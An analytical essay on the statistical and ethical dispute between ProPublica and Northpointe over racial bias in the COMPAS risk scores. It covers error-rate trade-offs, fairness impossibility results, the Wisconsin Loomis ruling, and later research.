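ProPublica used a Cox survival model to follow 10,314 people from the day of their assessment until a new offense or April 1, 2016, leaving out time in custody. People with high scores were arrested at 3.5 times the rate of people with low scores. Northpointe had found a ratio of 5.6 in its 2009 study.

The reporters then checked whether this ratio, called a hazard ratio, differed by race. It was 3.61 for white defendants and 2.99 for black defendants, and they concluded that the score was "performing differently among racial subgroups". The p-value for the difference was 0.057, meaning that if the true ratios were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6 percent of the time. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 5 percent. Flores and colleagues said that with more than 10,000 people the reporters should have used 0.1 percent, and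 accused them of "data torturing".

The accusation seems excessive to me, since ProPublica printed the p-value and called the result "almost statistically significant". But the result is too weak to support their conclusion, and they found no significant difference for violent crime.

The gap is also easy to misinterpret because the ratios compare high scorers with low scorers of the same race. Low-scoring black defendants had a rate of new arrests about 32 percent higher than low-scoring white defendants, and the rate for high-scoring black defendants was still slightly higher than for high-scoring white defendants. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica said that black defendants with higher scores were less risky than comparable white defendants after it corrected for age, gender and prior crimes, but the survival model it published doesn't include any of those corrections.

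### AUC and the smoothed curves

The parties agreed more closely on AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest also had a higher score than one who did not. ProPublica reported concordance, a version of the same measure that takes time into account:

| General recidivism score | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| ProPublica | 0.625 | 0.623 |
| Northpointe's 2009 study | 0.69 | 0.67 |
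| Flores and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.70 |

ProPublica's figures are lower partly because its main model used only the three risk levels. When ProPublica used all ten scores, overall concordance rose from 0.636 to 0.664. In Northpointe's study, 0.70 or above was satisfactory and 0.60 to 0.70 was low to moderate. Flores and colleagues used a more generous scale, on which their overall figure of 0.71 counted as strong.

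They argued that the similar AUCs for black and white defendants contradicted ProPublica's conclusions, but AUC can't settle that because it measures how well the score ranks people within one group. If Northpointe added the same amount to every black defendant's raw score, the ranking among black defendants and the AUC based on those raw scores would stay the same. But more black defendants would cross the cut-off, and their false positive rate would rise.

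The last dispute between Northpointe and ProPublica was over ROC curves. An ROC curve plots the true positive rate, which is the share of people with a new arrest whom the score flagged, against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. The area under it is the AUC. Northpointe published curves for black and white defendants that nearly coincided. ProPublica objected that the company had smoothed the curves, which hid differences between the groups. It argued that smoothing suits a continuous measurement but not a score that can only be a whole number from 1 to 10. ProPublica published unsmoothed curves that showed the differences.

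ProPublica was right about the smoothing, but its main finding does not depend on that point. Even if the two curves were identical, the same cut-off could fall at different points on them and produce different error rates for each group. At a cut-off of 5, COMPAS flagged 72 percent of the black defendants who had a new arrest and 45 percent of those who did not. For white defendants, the figures were 52 and 23 percent.

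## How the company, researchers and courts responded

Northpointe's main argument was simpler than the dispute over ROC curves. In July 2016 the company published a 37-page report on ProPublica's data. In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, a public statement about the results, it "unequivocally" rejected the conclusion that COMPAS was racially biased. Northpointe's analysts had taken each risk label and counted how often it turned out to be wrong:

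| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled higher risk, no new arrest | 805 of 2,174 (37%) | 349 of 854 (41%) |
| Labeled low risk, new arrest | 532 of 1,522 (35%) | 461 of 1,600 (29%) |

Each percentage in the top row is 100 minus the positive predictive value. The two are close, so the higher-risk label meant about the same thing for both groups, which is called predictive parity. If anything, the label was wrong slightly less often for black defendants. The parity is only rough, because the gap in the bottom row is too large to be chance and Barenstein's correction changes the top row to about 45 and 51 percent.

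In a plain-language reply to Northpointe, ProPublica agreed that black and white defendants with higher-risk labels went on to commit new crimes at the same rate, about 60 percent.

### The caption and the two points of view

Northpointe also accused ProPublica of passing off one kind of error as another. The article's row "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend" reads like a description of the 37 and 41 percent above, but it gave the false positive rates. ProPublica answered "Not so" in its technical response, saying that Northpointe was describing predictive values, while the article had reported false positive rates. ProPublica was right about the numbers, but its reply didn't address the complaint about the caption.

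The plain-language reply then made the mistake outright, saying that "349 of the 1,488 categorized as higher risk" had no new arrest. But 1,488 is the number of white defendants with no new arrest, and only 854 white defendants were categorized as higher risk. The next sentence said that 45 percent of black defendants with higher-risk labels were misclassified, when the correct figure is 37 percent. The mix-up is common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* also defines the false positive rate as a share of the people the algorithm flagged.

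ProPublica had a better case for using the false positive rate than for the caption. Northpointe had dismissed the rate as being of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". A judge who sees a high score can't know whether the person will be arrested again, so a rate calculated only among people with no new arrest does little to help the judge interpret the score. ProPublica replied that things look different to defendants, especially those wrongly flagged. Someone who will not be arrested again would want to know the chance of being labeled higher risk anyway, and in Broward that chance was nearly twice as high for black defendants as for white defendants. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told ProPublica that a score might be unbiased for the person passing sentence, but "from the perspective of a criminal defendant it could be biased".

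Two other arguments in the reply are weaker. One came from Danielle Citron, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, who objected to "a 40% inaccurate result, that is skewed against a subordinated group". But 40 percent is the share of higher-risk labels that were wrong, and that share was not skewed against black defendants.

ProPublica also pointed out that COMPAS rated 59 percent of black defendants higher risk when only 51 percent had a new arrest, and rated 35 percent of white defendants higher risk when 39 percent had one. This pattern depends on the cut-off. If only scores of 8 to 10 count as higher risk, the error rates at that cut-off imply that COMPAS flagged about 27 percent of black defendants and 11 percent of white defendants. Both figures are far below the share of each group that had a new arrest.

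In a study of the exchange for the *UC Davis Law Review Online*, Hamilton (2019) treats each side's choice of error measure as a debating strategy. Northpointe also raised smaller complaints, such as that ProPublica had not checked whether the scores came from different norm groups. ProPublica answered that it had used the labels the defendants received, which seems right for a study of how those labels worked in Broward.

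### Why both sets of figures are right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected. If two groups have different base rates, an imperfect score with equal positive predictive values must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both.

To see why, take a group of N people with a base rate of p. Of these, pN have a new arrest, and the score correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. For each person it correctly flags, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate, or FPR:

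FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The Broward counts give:

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | 1,901/1,795 = 1.059 | 966/1,488 = 0.649 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 805/1,369 = 0.588 | 349/505 = 0.691 |
| 1 − FNR | 1,369/1,901 = 0.720 | 505/966 = 0.523 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |

The equation has to match the data because it only rearranges the counts. It is more useful for working out what would happen if COMPAS had treated the groups more equally. If both groups had the overall positive predictive value of 61 percent and the overall false negative rate of 37.4 percent, the last two terms would be the same for both. The false positive rates would still be about 42 percent for black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. The difference in base rates alone would produce a gap of 16 percentage points, compared with the 21 points that ProPublica found.

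Equalizing the false positive rates would leave the two groups with unequal false negative rates. If both groups had a false positive rate of 35 percent and the positive predictive value stayed at 61 percent, the score would miss about 48 percent of the black defendants who had a new arrest and only 16 percent of the white defendants who did.

A more accurate score would narrow the gap more. With a positive predictive value of 90 percent and a false negative rate of 10 percent in both groups, the false positive rates would be about 11 and 6 percent. So Northpointe could fairly say that some gap was unavoidable for a score with predictive parity, but not that it had to be so large.

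Chouldechova found that COMPAS roughly satisfied predictive parity at cut-offs of 5 and above, but that its error rates differed between black and white defendants across the range of cut-offs. She called fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and did not conclude that the score was fair. She also calculated how unequal error rates could affect jail time. If a higher-risk label added 30 days in jail and a low-risk label added none, black defendants with no new arrest would spend an average of 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants with no new arrest (30 times the gap in false positive rates). Among defendants with a new arrest, black defendants would spend an average of 5.9 more days in jail. The calculation does not apply where a high score brings help, such as a place in a treatment program.

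In 2016, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result about calibrated scores, meaning scores for which people with the same score have the same chance of a new arrest whichever group they belong to. If the groups' overall rates of new arrest differ and the predictions are imperfect, the groups' average scores cannot match both among people who are arrested again and among people who are not.

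Researchers later examined whether conditions weaker than calibration also conflict with equal error rates. One such condition, base rate tracking, requires differences between groups' average scores to match the differences in their base rates. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, proved that this condition also conflicts with equal error rates outside trivial cases. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, found that another weakened form of calibration, which they call spanning, does not.

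The base rates also show how ProPublica misread its likelihood ratios. Multiplying a likelihood ratio by a group's odds of a new arrest gives updated odds, which can be converted to a probability. For black defendants, 1.059 × 1.61 = 1.70, or a probability of 63 percent. For white defendants, 0.649 × 2.23 = 1.45, or 59 percent. The ratios alone can't show who is more likely to reoffend because they are, as ProPublica itself said, "independent of base rate".

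### Are unequal false positive rates unfair?

The arithmetic is settled, and the remaining disagreement is about ethics. A few months after the article, Corbett-Davies and three co-authors (2016) wrote in the *Washington Post* that the heart of the dispute was "a subtle ethical question".

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false positive rates are not in themselves unfair. He imagines a teacher who grades papers from two class sections. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher makes mistakes, but 80 percent of the Bs are correct in both sections. In Section 1 the teacher gives 10 Bs, two of them wrong, so 10 percent of the papers that deserved an A got a B. In Section 2 the teacher gives 20 Bs, four of them wrong, so the figure is 40 percent.

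Filbert, one of those four, complains that being in Section 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way there, and a B would have had the same 20 percent chance of being wrong. Filbert can complain that the teacher made a mistake, but not that the grading was unfair to his section.

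Long also considers a program that gives money to defendants at high risk of a new arrest. To equalize the false positive rates, the program would have to set a higher cut-off for black defendants, and would turn some of them away while paying white defendants with the same risk. He thinks a real measure of fairness would not lead to this.

One weakness of the grading example is that the teacher's Bs are equally reliable in both sections but the As are not, since 18 of 20 are correct in Section 1 and only 6 of 10 in Section 2. *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, 2023) removes this problem by changing the numbers, which also makes the example much harder to accept. In its version, Buddhist and Muslim students hand in papers, and two thirds of the As and two thirds of the Bs are correct in each group. But of the students who deserve an A, 200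 of 201 Muslims get one, compared with 2 of 102 Buddhists. It would be hard to tell the 100 Buddhists who deserved an A and got a B that the grading was fair to them as a group.

Loi and colleagues propose that people who are equal in whatever justifies different outcomes should have the same prospects, regardless of their group. If a paper's quality justifies its grade, the Buddhist students have grounds for complaint. Which of the two measures matters depends on what justifies the outcome, so error rates don't always have to be equal. Loi and colleagues accept that often neither measure will matter.

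In Broward, the answer depends on what could justify jailing someone before trial. If the justification is what the person would go on to do, black defendants with no new arrest have the same kind of complaint as the Buddhist students. If it is the person's risk based on the evidence at the hearing, judges should treat people with the same risk alike, as Long argues. Judges can only act on the evidence they have, which favors Long's view.

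But Long's view depends on the score measuring the right risk, and he doubts that COMPAS does. If police are more likely to arrest black people for the same conduct, a score that predicts arrests equally well for both groups will overstate how often black defendants reoffend. Long also accepts that jail may do more harm to black defendants and their communities, which could justify a higher cut-off for them. He thinks the fairest thing in most cases would be to abolish pretrial detention.

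Some positions fall between ProPublica's and Long's. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that a difference in the ratio of false positives to false negatives is not itself unfair, but is a reason to suspect unfairness. In ProPublica's counts, COMPAS wrongly flagged about 150 black defendants for every 100 it wrongly labeled low risk, compared with about 76 for every 100 among white defendants. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, questions calibration as a test of fairness, arguing that people don't think a hiring process is unfairly biased just because it lacks calibration, and sees no clear reason to judge algorithms differently.

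### The Wisconsin Supreme Court

While the statisticians argued, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide what to do with the scores. Eric Loomis's lawyer argued his appeal on April 5, 2016, about seven weeks before ProPublica published its article. The court decided the case, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), on July 13, about seven weeks after the article.

Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three risk scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years of confinement and five of supervision. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process because the secret formula kept him from checking its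 accuracy, and because the score relied on data about groups instead of on him and took gender into account.

The justices rejected all three arguments but restricted how judges could use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and they cannot be the deciding factor in whether someone can be safely supervised in the community. Any presentence report with COMPAS scores must also carry a written warning. The warning must state, among other things, that the formula is secret, that no one had yet validated COMPAS on a Wisconsin population, and that some studies had raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.

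The court cited ProPublica's work to support its concerns about race. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley summarized the Broward findings, noted that Northpointe disputed them, and wrote that "this study and others raise concerns" about how the risk factors correlate with race. She added in a footnote that the court was in no position to judge the research and did not endorse any of it.

The opinion cited the article as evidence that COMPAS predicts recidivism better for white offenders than for black offenders, which is one of ProPublica's least certain results. ProPublica's concordance figures for the two groups were almost identical, and the difference it found in the survival analysis was not statistically significant. The required warning mentions higher ratings for minority offenders in general but omits ProPublica's main finding, which was about errors among defendants with no new arrest.

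None of this helped Loomis. The sentencing judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that he had given it "little or no weight". That is hard to reconcile with the sentencing hearing, where he listed the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

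The Loomis decision partly supported both sides. In *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, equivant announced that the court had affirmed the use of COMPAS in sentencing. ProPublica reported the same result but emphasized the limits, quoting Bradley's statement that the court was "circumscribing its use". The subtitle of a *Harvard Law Review* comment, *State v. Loomis* (2017), mentions the warning requirement.

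### Later research

The article, which Long describes as "Pulitzer-nominated", also had wide influence outside the courts. In *The Biased Algorithm*, Hamilton writes that ProPublica "kickstarted a public debate" and that more than 100 legal, watchdog and minority rights groups later signed a statement questioning the fairness of risk algorithms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the COMPAS dispute with starting the research literature on algorithmic fairness. It adds that this origin led many researchers to assume that mathematical formulas are important for judging fairness, an assumption others dispute.

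In January 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid published a study in *Science Advances* that questioned whether COMPAS was worth using. They found that a model with two inputs, age and number of prior convictions, predicted about as well as COMPAS. They also asked people to make the predictions. Telling these people a defendant's race changed neither their accuracy nor the racial gap in their errors, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI.

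The article concludes that ProPublica was wrong about racial bias. The experiment supports the narrower point that a gap like the one ProPublica found can arise even when the person making the prediction does not know the defendant's race. COMPAS did not use race either. The experiment does not show that the other information, such as arrest records, is free of bias.

equivant replied that Dressel and Farid had wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs and had not tested their results on an independent sample. The first complaint is about how they described COMPAS, and it doesn't make the two-input model any less accurate. The second is more serious, because a simple model that works in Broward might do worse elsewhere.

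In *Predictive Power at What Cost*, Jabri (2019) used risk scores and new pretrial case records from Broward County for 2013 to 2016 to study which information a risk score should include. She found that adding data about defendants' neighborhoods barely improved the predictions but substantially widened racial and economic gaps in risk scores and false positive rates. A county could narrow the racial gap with almost no loss of accuracy by leaving out inputs like these.
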